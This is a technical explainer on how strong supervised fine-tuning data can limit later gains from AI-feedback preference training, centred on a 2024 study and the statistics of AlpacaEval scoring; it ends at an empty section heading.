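# Why stronger supervised fine-tuning data can limit later gains from AI feedback

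## The two training stages and the claim about their limit

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then train it further, classically in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers labelled to show which is better, and the training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. At first, people wrote the answers and labelled the pairs. Since 2023, strong language models have done much of both, and labels from a model are called AI feedback.

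*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) reported that the second stage, AI feedback, adds a great deal when the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before it used a weak model's answers, but almost nothing when it used a strong model's. If this is right, some of the improvement that developers had credited to AI feedback came from making up for mediocre SFT data.

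### From base model to assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows that a base model can supply a requested fact but fail to stop there. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

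In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attributed this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. Their remedy, InstructGPT, set the pattern for later work. Contractors wrote example answers for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts, then ranked model outputs for a set of about 33,000. Human raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Lambert describes later pipelines, from 2024 to 2026, that add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers or merge several specialist models into one, but SFT still comes first.

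Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset $D$. The loss falls as the model gives the written answer more probability, token by token. Nothing in it measures whether the answer is any good.

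Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, asked their open 7-billion-parameter chat model how much a startup spends in total if it spends 8,000 dollars on software in its first year and half that amount in its second. If this prompt were in the SFT set, a stronger model would write an answer such as "8,000 plus 4,000 makes 12,000 dollars", and SFT would raise the probability of each token of that answer in turn.

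### Learning from comparisons

After SFT, the model answers in the right form, but its answers are often wrong. For the second stage, a developer collects two answers to the same prompt, say one that gives 16,000 dollars and one that gives 12,000, and asks a judge which is better. The one the judge picks is the preferred answer $y_w$, and the other is the rejected answer $y_l$.

To learn from such choices, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$, the reward, and makes the outcome of a comparison depend on the difference between two scores:

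$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. A developer can fit a reward model to the labels by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

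Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, written $\pi$, to produce answers with high reward while staying near the SFT model it started from, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

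$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as $p$ puts probability on answers that are unlikely under $q$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the model being trained can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

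Lambert shows in *Lecture 7* that minimising the SFT loss on another model's text amounts to minimising the KL divergence from that model's distribution to the student's. Perfect SFT would therefore copy the source model exactly, including its mistakes. Preference optimisation has no source to copy, so in principle it can move the student towards any outputs that earn a higher reward.

How far it goes depends on the starting point. The objective above has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the first step of their method:

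$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If the SFT model in the startup example gives the right total in 20% of its samples, and the right total earns 1 point more reward than a wrong one, the best policy is right about 40% of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and nearly always at $\beta = 0.1$. If the SFT model had given the right total zero probability, no value of $\beta$ would have helped, because the formula multiplies the SFT model's probabilities.

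Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to express the reward through the ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, then put that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. An awkward normalising term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $g_\theta(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since SFT. Then

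$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one does. Each update gives the most weight to pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

Zephyr was trained with SFT and then DPO, and Tunstall and colleagues show its answers to the startup question after each stage. After SFT, it gave 16,000 dollars. After DPO, it worked through the two years and gave 12,000. When asked next about a third year at half the second year's spending, the SFT version gave 8,000 dollars. The DPO version correctly gave 2,000, but then added up the three years wrongly. Tunstall and colleagues chose this example to show DPO favorably, so it illustrates the change but doesn't measure its size. They also tried DPO on the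 base model without SFT. That model failed to learn the chat format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers, which is one reason nearly everyone runs SFT first.

### Teacher, critic and evaluator

A strong language model can have three roles in this process. As a *teacher*, it writes the answers for SFT. As a *critic*, it picks the better of two answers to produce the training preferences. As an *evaluator*, it compares answers after training to produce the score. Most of the numbers here come from AlpacaEval. Its evaluator compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

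Sharma and colleagues use these three names, and in some of their experiments GPT-4 fills all three roles. Other papers use the names more loosely. Tunstall and colleagues, for example, call GPT-4 a teacher when it rates answers, a role Sharma and colleagues call the critic. The distinction matters because the roles may go to models of different quality, and because one model may fill several roles. When the same model is both critic and evaluator, preference optimisation trains towards the same judgements that later decide the score, so one would expect it to beat plain imitation on that test.

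### A mismatch in the 2023 datasets

AI feedback became popular partly because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs 1 to 10 dollars or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The decisive resource for open models was the UltraFeedback dataset. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took about 64,000 prompts, had four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 answer each one, and used GPT-4 to score every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A year after the first models were trained on it, Interconnects' *Tülu 3* still called it arguably the best preference dataset in open recipes.

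The SFT datasets of the time came from a weaker model than the AI feedback did. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations, and LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) made it a standard resource by fine-tuning on about 70,000 of them. Sharma and colleagues treat the ShareGPT answers as coming from GPT-3.5. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling high-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) describes how two copies of ChatGPT generated UltraChat, another popular dataset, with one playing the user and the other replying. So a typical open model learned first from GPT-3.5's answers and then from GPT-4's feedback.

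In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported large gains from applying DPO on UltraFeedback to their Tülu 2 models. AlpacaEval win rates rose from 73.9% to 85.1% at 7 billion parameters, from 78.9% to 89.5% at 13 billion, and from 86.6% to 95.1% at 70 billion. The mismatch was only partial in their case. About a third of their SFT mixture was ShareGPT, but some 50,000 of the mixture's 326,000 examples used answers from GPT-4.

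Zephyr is a purer case, using UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO. Its final version, trained with three passes over the preference data, reached a 90.6% win rate on AlpacaEval, against 85.7% after SFT alone. A single pass changed the win rate by less than half a point, well inside the margin of error, but the model's score on MT-Bench rose from 6.64 to 7.00. GPT-4 grades MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10.

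Tunstall and colleagues tested whether imitation could have done the same job as preference optimisation. They gave the SFT model another round of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-rated answers, and its win rate fell to 78.5%. This is weaker evidence for preference optimisation than it looks, because most of those answers came from models weaker than GPT-4. UltraFeedback drew four models from a pool of 17 for each prompt, so GPT-4 answered only about a quarter of the prompts. Nobody had tested what would happen if GPT-4 wrote all the SFT answers.

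### Two kinds of gain

The benefit of AI feedback can be measured against two baselines. The *gain over the starting model* is the model's score after preference optimisation minus its score after SFT. The *gain over SFT on all prompts* is the same final score minus the score of a model fine-tuned on teacher answers to every prompt.

The two gains can have opposite signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 10,000 prompts. The teacher answers 1,000 of them, and SFT on those answers gives a win rate of 50%. The critic labels pairs of answers to the other 9,000, and DPO raises the win rate to 62%, a gain of 12 points over the starting model. If the teacher had answered all 10,000 prompts, SFT alone would have reached 65%, so the gain over SFT on all prompts is minus 3 points. The critic's labels improved the model, but more answers from the teacher would have improved it further.

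That second comparison matters more with AI feedback than with human feedback. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. But a language model has to read both answers before judging them, and Sharma and colleagues note that this can take more resources than generating an answer.

The second gain also depends on which model's answers are used to train the comparison model. If a pipeline starts from GPT-3.5's answers and the comparison model is trained on GPT-4's, a negative result may show only that GPT-4's answers are better training data. Sharma and colleagues ran that comparison, then a stricter one in which GPT-4 supplied the training answers for both models and also served as the critic.

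They claim that as the SFT distribution (the source of the imitated answers, described by who wrote them and how good they are) gets stronger, preference optimisation adds less to the model it starts from, and the full pipeline loses its advantage over imitating the same teacher on every prompt. This ceiling applies to what a given critic's labels add after a given round of imitation. The model could still improve by other means. For example, Sharma and colleagues expect AI feedback to do better when some of the answers being compared are better than the model's usual output.

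## The 2024 experiment that found the ceiling

Sharma and colleagues, six researchers at Stanford University and Toyota Research Institute, posted their study in February 2024, and NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, published it later that year. They asked whether a developer who can query a strong model such as GPT-4 should use it to write answers for SFT or to label preferences for AI feedback.

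### How they set it up

Sharma and colleagues used the same prompts throughout, about 46,000 taken from single-turn ShareGPT conversations, in which a user asks once and the assistant replies once. They attribute the original answers to GPT-3.5. They then had GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude answer the prompts too. The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

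Plain SFT used one teacher's answers to all 46,000 prompts. The two-stage pipeline split the prompts:

1. The base model learned from the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, about 4,600.
2. The resulting model, the student, answered each of the other 41,400 or so. Each of its answers went into a pair with the teacher's answer to the same prompt.
3. The critic picked the better answer in each pair.
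4. DPO trained the student on those choices.

The critic's short instructions were to choose the output that best matched the user's request, and they allowed the choice to be subjective. They included one worked example, in which a plain description of an ophthalmologist's job beats a jokey one about a doctor who pokes at your eyes. The critic could reply only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)".

AI feedback pipelines usually pair two of the student's own answers. Sharma and colleagues instead put a teacher's answer in each pair, because they found that this produced better models and they wanted to test AI feedback at its strongest. They also used the same model, with the same instructions, as critic and evaluator. This affects how the scores should be interpreted, but it should also have favoured AI feedback.

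With GPT-4 as critic, the design gives four recipes:

| Recipe | Answers used in SFT | Pairs used in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 SFT | GPT-3.5's, all prompts | None |
| GPT-3.5 SFT, then GPT-4 feedback | GPT-3.5's, 10% of prompts | GPT-3.5 against student, 90% of prompts |
| GPT-4 SFT | GPT-4's, all prompts | None |
| GPT-4 SFT, then GPT-4 feedback | GPT-4's, 10% of prompts | GPT-4 against student, 90% of prompts |

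### GPT-4's feedback after GPT-3.5's answers

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, most base models had a win rate more than 10 points higher after the two-stage pipeline than after SFT on all of GPT-3.5's answers. Llama 7B was the exception and gained much less.

Sharma and colleagues present most of their scores as bar charts, but they give a few numbers for Mistral 7B. DPO raised its win rate by 14.43 points over the SFT model, and the win rate after DPO was 71.1%. If both numbers describe the same run, the SFT model's win rate was about 57%.

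So the remaining 41,400 prompts improved the model more with GPT-4's labels than with GPT-3.5's answers, but those answers were fairly easy to beat. When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on growing shares of the prompts, its score rose quickly and then flattened, and SFT on every prompt barely beat SFT on 10% of them. If other base models behave the same way, another 41,400 answers from GPT-3.5 added very little, and any useful signal from a better model would have helped more.

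### GPT-4's answers against GPT-4's labels

Next, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on GPT-4's answers to all 46,000 prompts, with no preference training. For every base model, this matched or beat fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers followed by training on GPT-4's feedback.

They found this surprising, since only the pipeline trains on the evaluator's judgements. GPT-4's own answers needn't be the ones it would rate highest.

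But an answer carries far more information than a label. A label indicates only which of two answers GPT-4 preferred, which is at most one bit. If both answers to a coding question contain the same bug, the label can't reveal it. An answer from GPT-4 gives the student several hundred tokens from a better model, possibly including the correct code.

Earlier evidence also suggested that the teacher matters this much. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) sorted ShareGPT conversations by the model that wrote them and fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on each set and on both together. The AlpacaEval win rate was 76.5% with about 64,000 conversations from GPT-3.5, 85.8% with only 6,000 from GPT-4, and 78.6% with all 70,000, so adding the weaker answers to the stronger ones lowered the win rate. But the two sets had different prompts, and people may have asked GPT-4 different kinds of questions, which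 could explain some of the gap. Sharma and colleagues removed that explanation by giving every teacher the same prompts.

Wang and colleagues also found a way to use the weaker answers. They tagged each training conversation with the name of the model that wrote it, gave GPT-4's conversations ten times the weight, and supplied the GPT-4 tag at test time. The win rate rose to 89.5%, from 85.8% with GPT-4's conversations alone. Tags without the extra weight gave 89.1%. Here, information about quality added something to imitation of a strong teacher, though this wasn't preference optimisation, since nobody compared two answers to the same prompt. However, strong answers were scarce in that dataset, and Sharma and colleagues had nearly eight times as many.

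Their count also slightly affects how to read the 2024 study. If GPT-4 wrote the same share of the single-turn conversations as of ShareGPT as a whole, about 4,000 of the 46,000 "GPT-3.5" answers came from GPT-4. The weak teacher would then have been slightly stronger than GPT-3.5 alone, and the measured difference between the teachers would be slightly smaller than the true one.

Still, the better teacher alone could explain this result, which is why Sharma and colleagues went on to the stricter test.

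### GPT-4 as teacher and critic

In the stricter test, GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers for the pipeline too. SFT on 10% of GPT-4's answers produced a much better starting model than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers had. DPO then used pairs of one GPT-4 answer and one student answer, and GPT-4 chose between them. Sharma and colleagues found that the full pipeline had little or no advantage over SFT on GPT-4's answers to every prompt.

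Both methods trained on GPT-4's answers to all 46,000 prompts, since one answer in every pair the pipeline used came from GPT-4. The pipeline also used 41,400 of the student's own answers and 41,400 labels from GPT-4, but plain SFT did about as well without them. Plain SFT also cost less because it didn't need the labels.

How this result bears on the two kinds of gain depends on the amount of SFT data. Let $s_{10}$ and $s_{100}$ be the scores after SFT on 10% and on 100% of the teacher's answers, and let $p$ be the score of the full pipeline. Then

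$$\underbrace{(p - s_{10})}_{\text{gain over the starting model}} - \underbrace{(p - s_{100})}_{\text{gain over SFT on all prompts}} = s_{100} - s_{10}$$

On Llama 7B, SFT on all of GPT-4's answers scored about the same as SFT on 10% of them, so if DPO's gain over one of these models is near zero, its gain over the other must be too. The two gains differ when a base model keeps improving as it sees more of GPT-4's answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SFT on 10% of the answers scores 70%, SFT on all of them scores 75%, and SFT on 10% followed by DPO also scores 75%. DPO has then improved its starting model by 5 points but only matched SFT on all the answers. The evidence that AI feedback loses its advantage over more SFT is therefore broader than the evidence that it stops improving the model at all.

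When Sharma and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 as teacher, they changed both the SFT answers and the answers in the DPO pairs. The smaller gain could come from the stronger starting model, the new pairs, or both. An experiment that varied the two separately would have distinguished these causes, for example by starting from the GPT-3.5 SFT model and then running DPO on pairs that included GPT-4's answers.

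The scores also have some noise in them. Sharma and colleagues attach an error of 1.60 points to Mistral 7B's win rate of 71.1%, which is what the usual formula for a proportion gives with 805 test prompts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.711 \times 0.289}{805}} \approx 0.016$$

This error covers chance in the choice of test prompts but not differences between repeated training runs. Sharma and colleagues explain that the cost of re-collecting the teacher datasets limited their ability to assess significance. If the errors in two such scores are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.3 points. A gain of 14.43 points is about six times that, so chance can't explain it. But a difference of less than 4 or 5 points between GPT-4 SFT and the pipeline, in either direction, could easily be chance. For a single base model, "little or no benefit" could therefore still mean a real benefit of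 a few points, though the similar results on several base models make a large hidden benefit unlikely.

### Claude in place of GPT-4

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude as critic and evaluator. After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, Claude's feedback added more than 10 points. SFT on Claude's answers to all the prompts did about as well as those two steps combined, or better. Both results match the pattern with GPT-4.

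Sharma and colleagues ran the strict test, with Claude as both teacher and critic, only on Llama 7B. Claude's feedback brought no improvement there, and the pipeline ended below SFT on all of Claude's answers. Llama 7B does seem to respond to AI feedback in other settings. It gained little from GPT-4's feedback after GPT-3.5 SFT, but the paper names that result as the only exception to the large gains, which implies that Llama 7B did respond to Claude's feedback when GPT-3.5 was the teacher. If so, the missing gain with Claude as teacher is informative and doesn't just reflect a base model that barely responds to AI feedback, although the test covers only one base model.

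The replication also varied how much stronger the critic was than the teacher. In the AlpacaEval scores that Wang and colleagues list, GPT-4 wins 95.3% of comparisons, Claude 88.4% and GPT-3.5 86.1%. Claude's lead over GPT-3.5 is only a quarter as large as GPT-4's, yet its feedback also added over 10 points. Part of the reason may be that Claude graded the models trained on its own feedback, while GPT-4 produced the scores in that list. The size of the gain doesn't simply depend on how far apart the teacher and critic are on a leaderboard.

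### Reinforcement learning in place of DPO

DPO learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, so it gets no feedback on the new answers the student produces as it improves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning method used to train InstructGPT, generates new answers throughout training and scores them with a reward model. It might therefore improve the student more with the same critic.

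An appendix in the published version of the study tests this on Mistral 7B after GPT-3.5 SFT. Sharma and colleagues first trained a reward model on the pairs they had used for DPO. It matched GPT-4's choice on 84% of 512 held-out pairs. They then ran PPO with five combinations of learning rate and KL penalty, and each time kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on held-out prompts.

The reward rose in almost every PPO run, but the AlpacaEval win rate hardly did, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.36. DPO had gained 14.43 points from the same starting model. Sharma and colleagues put the advantage of GPT-4 SFT at about 20 points, which could mean over the starting model or over the PPO model. In either case, SFT on the stronger teacher's answers did better than PPO, and better than DPO on the weaker teacher's.

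This is weak evidence about PPO. The best of five results, 3.36 points, is only about one and a half standard errors from zero. Sharma and colleagues trained the PPO models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by updating only a small set of added weights, and they think their limited computing budget may explain PPO's poor results. The reward model may also have been a problem, because every pair compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the student. It could have reached high accuracy partly by learning to tell the two models' answers apart, which would help little in ranking two answers by the student.

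No PPO run started from the model fine-tuned on GPT-4 data. The appendix supports the claim that a better teacher can help more than a better critic, but it doesn't test whether reinforcement learning on newly sampled answers would get past the ceiling.

### Does the design favour SFT?

The way the prompts were split could have biased the comparison. Sharma and colleagues would have preferred to compare SFT on all prompts with DPO on all prompts, but earlier work had found that preference training needs some SFT first. They used 10% of the prompts for SFT, because Llama 7B's score had flattened by that point, and the other 90% for AI feedback.

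Later work suggests that the 2024 study's split of 4,600 SFT examples and 41,400 pairs should suit AI feedback well. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) carried out more than 1,000 training runs on models of up to 8 billion parameters to find the best way to divide a fixed number of examples between SFT and preference data. Below 1,000 examples, pure SFT did best. With larger budgets, mixtures with more preference data did better. On summarisation, helpfulness and grade-school mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter in SFT worked as well as 20,000 with three quarters. Preference training without any SFT did poorly, especially in mathematics, but putting 10% of 10,000 examples into SFT largely fixed this. In early experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues also saw worse results when they used the same prompts in both stages, which the 2024 study did not do.

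The main result was that SFT plus preference training beat SFT alone at larger budgets, which may seem to contradict the ceiling. The mathematics task comes closest to the strict test, because GPT-4o produced both the SFT answers and the preference annotations. On that task, even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone. This fits the ceiling, although mathematics differs from open-ended chat in many other ways.

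The limit on answer length is a more serious concern. Sharma and colleagues limited each prompt to 256 tokens, and the prompt and answer together to 512, or somewhat under 400 English words. A long prompt left room for fewer than 200 words of answer. The limit cut off the ends of essays, detailed explanations and longer programs, whichever teacher wrote them.

This may have held down all the scores. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% after GPT-4's feedback, while Zephyr, which uses the same base model, scored 85.7% on AlpacaEval after SFT on ChatGPT's answers, before any preference training. Zephyr's SFT data included multi-turn conversations, so truncation can't be the only difference. But the comparison shows that Sharma and colleagues' weak-teacher baseline was low even for a model trained on GPT-3.5-class answers, and a low baseline can make AI feedback look more effective. It's less clear how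 short answers affect the strict test. If GPT-4's preferences matter most for long, complex answers, the experiment was unlikely to detect their effect.

Sharma and colleagues tuned the two methods unevenly. For SFT, they tried three learning rates and kept the best checkpoint. For DPO, they tried several checkpoints but used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$, 0.05, for every base model and teacher. DPO started from a well-tuned SFT model, so the full pipeline shared some of the benefit. But a DPO setting that works after GPT-3.5 SFT may change the model too little or too much after GPT-4 SFT, when the model is already closer to the answers it is learning to prefer. Testing more settings would have been feasible, at least for the smaller models. Ecosyste.ms' copy of the guide to the study's code, *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Language Models*, includes a Mistral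 7B example in which a DPO run takes 2 hours and 45 minutes on eight A100 processors.

I would expect better tuning to recover a few points.

Tuning the setting seems less likely to restore the 10 points or more that AI feedback added after GPT-3.5 SFT, because feedback produced those gains with the same fixed setting.

### What Sharma and colleagues concluded

Sharma and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they attribute the improvements from the second stage "virtually entirely" to using a weaker teacher than critic. In the body, they write that this mismatch may partly explain the gains. In the first version of the paper, they write in the caption for the strict test that SFT on the critic's answers "can potentially minimize" further gains. The more cautious statements fit the evidence better, given the noise in the scores and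 the narrow range of DPO settings.

Their even narrower "limited claim" is that taking the pipeline built for human feedback and replacing the people with AI models may be a poor choice for both performance and cost. They don't conclude that AI feedback is ineffective, but they expect it to need both better answers to compare and high-quality labels from the critic. They also note that developers may want AI feedback for other purposes, such as making a model safer, which AlpacaEval doesn't measure.

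Whether the claim about cost holds depends on prices. If each of the two answers a critic reads is about as long as the one a teacher would write, a label is cheaper when reading a token costs less than half as much as writing one, ignoring the prompt and instructions. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about 0.23 cents for each SFT answer from GPT-4o in their mathematics task and 0.11 cents for each preference annotation. At those prices, labels are cheaper, contrary to what Sharma and colleagues feared. In the strict test, though, the pipeline needed GPT-4's answers as well as its labels, so it cost more at any price.

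Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback, where gains over SFT are well documented. They suggest that people paid to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, and may not know enough to do so, but may still prefer detailed, well-informed answers when they see them. People would then be weak teachers but stronger critics, the situation in which preference training helped most in the experiments.

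The paper's main practical advice is that maintainers of SFT datasets such as ShareGPT and UltraChat should version them and regenerate the answers as stronger models appear. Otherwise, each new critic will be further ahead of the older model that wrote the answers, and AI feedback will seem to improve even if the method hasn't changed. Researchers testing a new feedback method can check for this by also running SFT on the critic's own answers to the same prompts.

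## How much of the ceiling comes from the scoring

Sharma and colleagues measured the ceiling with a single benchmark, AlpacaEval. If its scores rise little when an already good model improves, part of the ceiling could come from the benchmark rather than the training.

### What AlpacaEval measures

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) took the 805 instructions in *AlpacaFarm* from five public test sets, choosing a mix that resembled real requests to a demonstration chatbot. Typical examples are questions about the causes of the Great Depression and requests for toys that encourage imaginative play. In each comparison with text-davinci-003, the software shuffles the two answers so that any bias toward the first one averages out. Identical answers count as half a win.

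The AlpacaEval documentation reports a comparison of its GPT-4 judge with human annotators on about 650 instructions. The judge agreed with the majority of the annotators 69.2% of the time, while a single annotator agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. But a rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2%, only 7 points below the judge. Sharma and colleagues worded the judge's instructions differently, so these rates apply only roughly to their scores. The documentation also warns that simple instructions probably make the best models look closer to weaker ones than they are. If AI feedback after strong SFT helped mainly with difficult requests, AlpacaEval would miss most of the benefit.

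### Compression near the top

A win rate can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as a model approaches it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate depends on the reward gap between the model's answers and the baseline's. A model with a 50% win rate has a gap of 0. Raising its reward by 0.8 increases its win rate to $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 69%, a gain of 19 points. A model with an 85% win rate has a gap of 1.73, and the same increase in reward raises its win rate to $\sigma(2.53)$, or about 93%, a gain of only 8 points.

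This could produce something like the ceiling even if AI feedback always improved the answers by the same amount. The published numbers for Mistral 7B allow an estimate of the effect's size. After GPT-3.5 SFT, GPT-4's feedback raised the model's win rate from about 57% to 71%, a reward gain of 0.63. The roughly 20-point advantage of GPT-4 SFT implies a win rate of 77% to 80%. The table applies the same reward gain at several starting points.

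| Win rate before | Win rate after | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 71% | 14 | 6.1 |
| 77% | 86% | 9 | 4.9 |
| 80% | 88% | 8 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 | 3.3 |

So if feedback had helped the GPT-4-taught Mistral as much as the GPT-3.5-taught one, its score should have risen by 8 or 9 points. Compression explains why the gain would shrink from 14 points to 8 or 9, but not why it shrank to little or nothing. The model also had room to improve, since GPT-4 itself has a 95.3% win rate on the original leaderboard.

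The calculation treats all prompts as equally hard. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which flattens the curve, but the estimate of 0.63 comes from the same flattened curve, so most of the error should cancel. The last column shows that sampling error also shrinks near the top, so the gain doesn't become harder to detect as quickly as it shrinks.

A stronger baseline would lower every model's win rate. When AlpacaEval 2 replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, GPT-4's leaderboard win rate dropped from 95.3% to 23.6%. Against that baseline, compression would mostly affect weaker models, near the bottom of the scale, and a real gain from AI feedback after GPT-4 SFT would be easier to see.

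### How small a gain the test can detect

The standard error of a model's win rate is 1.6 to 1.8 points at the win rates Sharma and colleagues list, and about 1.5 points at 78%, near the likely score of GPT-4 SFT on Mistral 7B. If the errors are independent, the difference between two models at that level has a standard error of about 2.1 points. An observed difference then has to exceed about 4 points to be significant at the conventional 5% level, and the true difference has to be about 6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

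A reward gain of 0.25 is 40% of the gain Mistral 7B got after GPT-3.5 SFT. At this level, a gain of that size would show up as about 4 points, and the test would fail to detect it half the time.

The independence assumption makes these figures too cautious. Both models answer the same prompts, and a prompt on which text-davinci-003 did badly is an easy win for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for a paired comparison, which works with the difference between the models on each prompt:

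$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. If it is 0.5 and the two models have equal errors, the error of the difference equals that of a single model, 1.5 points instead of 2.1. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this equality holds approximately across many benchmarks and model pairs. If it also holds for win rates, which Wang's rule wasn't designed for, the threshold falls from 4 points to about 3, and a true gain of 4 points has an 80% chance of being detected.

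Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores would help further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that Wang uses as an example, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. Even at 2.5 times, the 14-point gain after GPT-3.5 SFT would be more than two standard errors from zero, but a null result in the strict test would rule out a much smaller range of possible gains.

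The choice of checkpoints can also bias the comparison. Sharma and colleagues tried more settings for SFT than for DPO, so if they chose checkpoints by AlpacaEval score, SFT had more chances to score well by chance. With nine SFT candidates and three DPO candidates of equal quality, SFT's advantage would be about one point, or less after accounting for the shared prompts.

### Length and style

AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge picks the longer answer 68% of the time when one is clearly longer, and the answer with a list 69% of the time when only one contains a list. The human annotators made the same choices 64% and 61% of the time. Preference optimisation can exploit this. In Dubois and colleagues' AlpacaFarm experiments, PPO more than doubled the average length of the SFT model's answers. Asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model gave a one-line list, while the PPO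 model explained each cause.

Some of the score gain from feedback after GPT-3.5 SFT may therefore come from longer answers. If SFT on GPT-4's answers already trains the student model to write at the length GPT-4 rates highly, later feedback can raise scores less by changing length. The ceiling would still be real in the scores, but it would partly reflect verbosity.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) corrected for answer length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. They then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's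 correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

Open models trained on preferences lost the most rank. One DPO-trained Mistral entry, which also picked the best of 16 samples for each answer, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. A GPT-4 version with answers less than half as long rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. This suggests that the same correction would reduce the 14-point gain in the 2024 study. It gives less reason to expect a hidden gain in the strict test, though there could be one if DPO made the GPT-4-taught model more concise.

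Length control has limits. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length. Sometimes a longer answer is also better because it contains more of what the user needs, and the correction then discounts some real quality.

### One model in several roles

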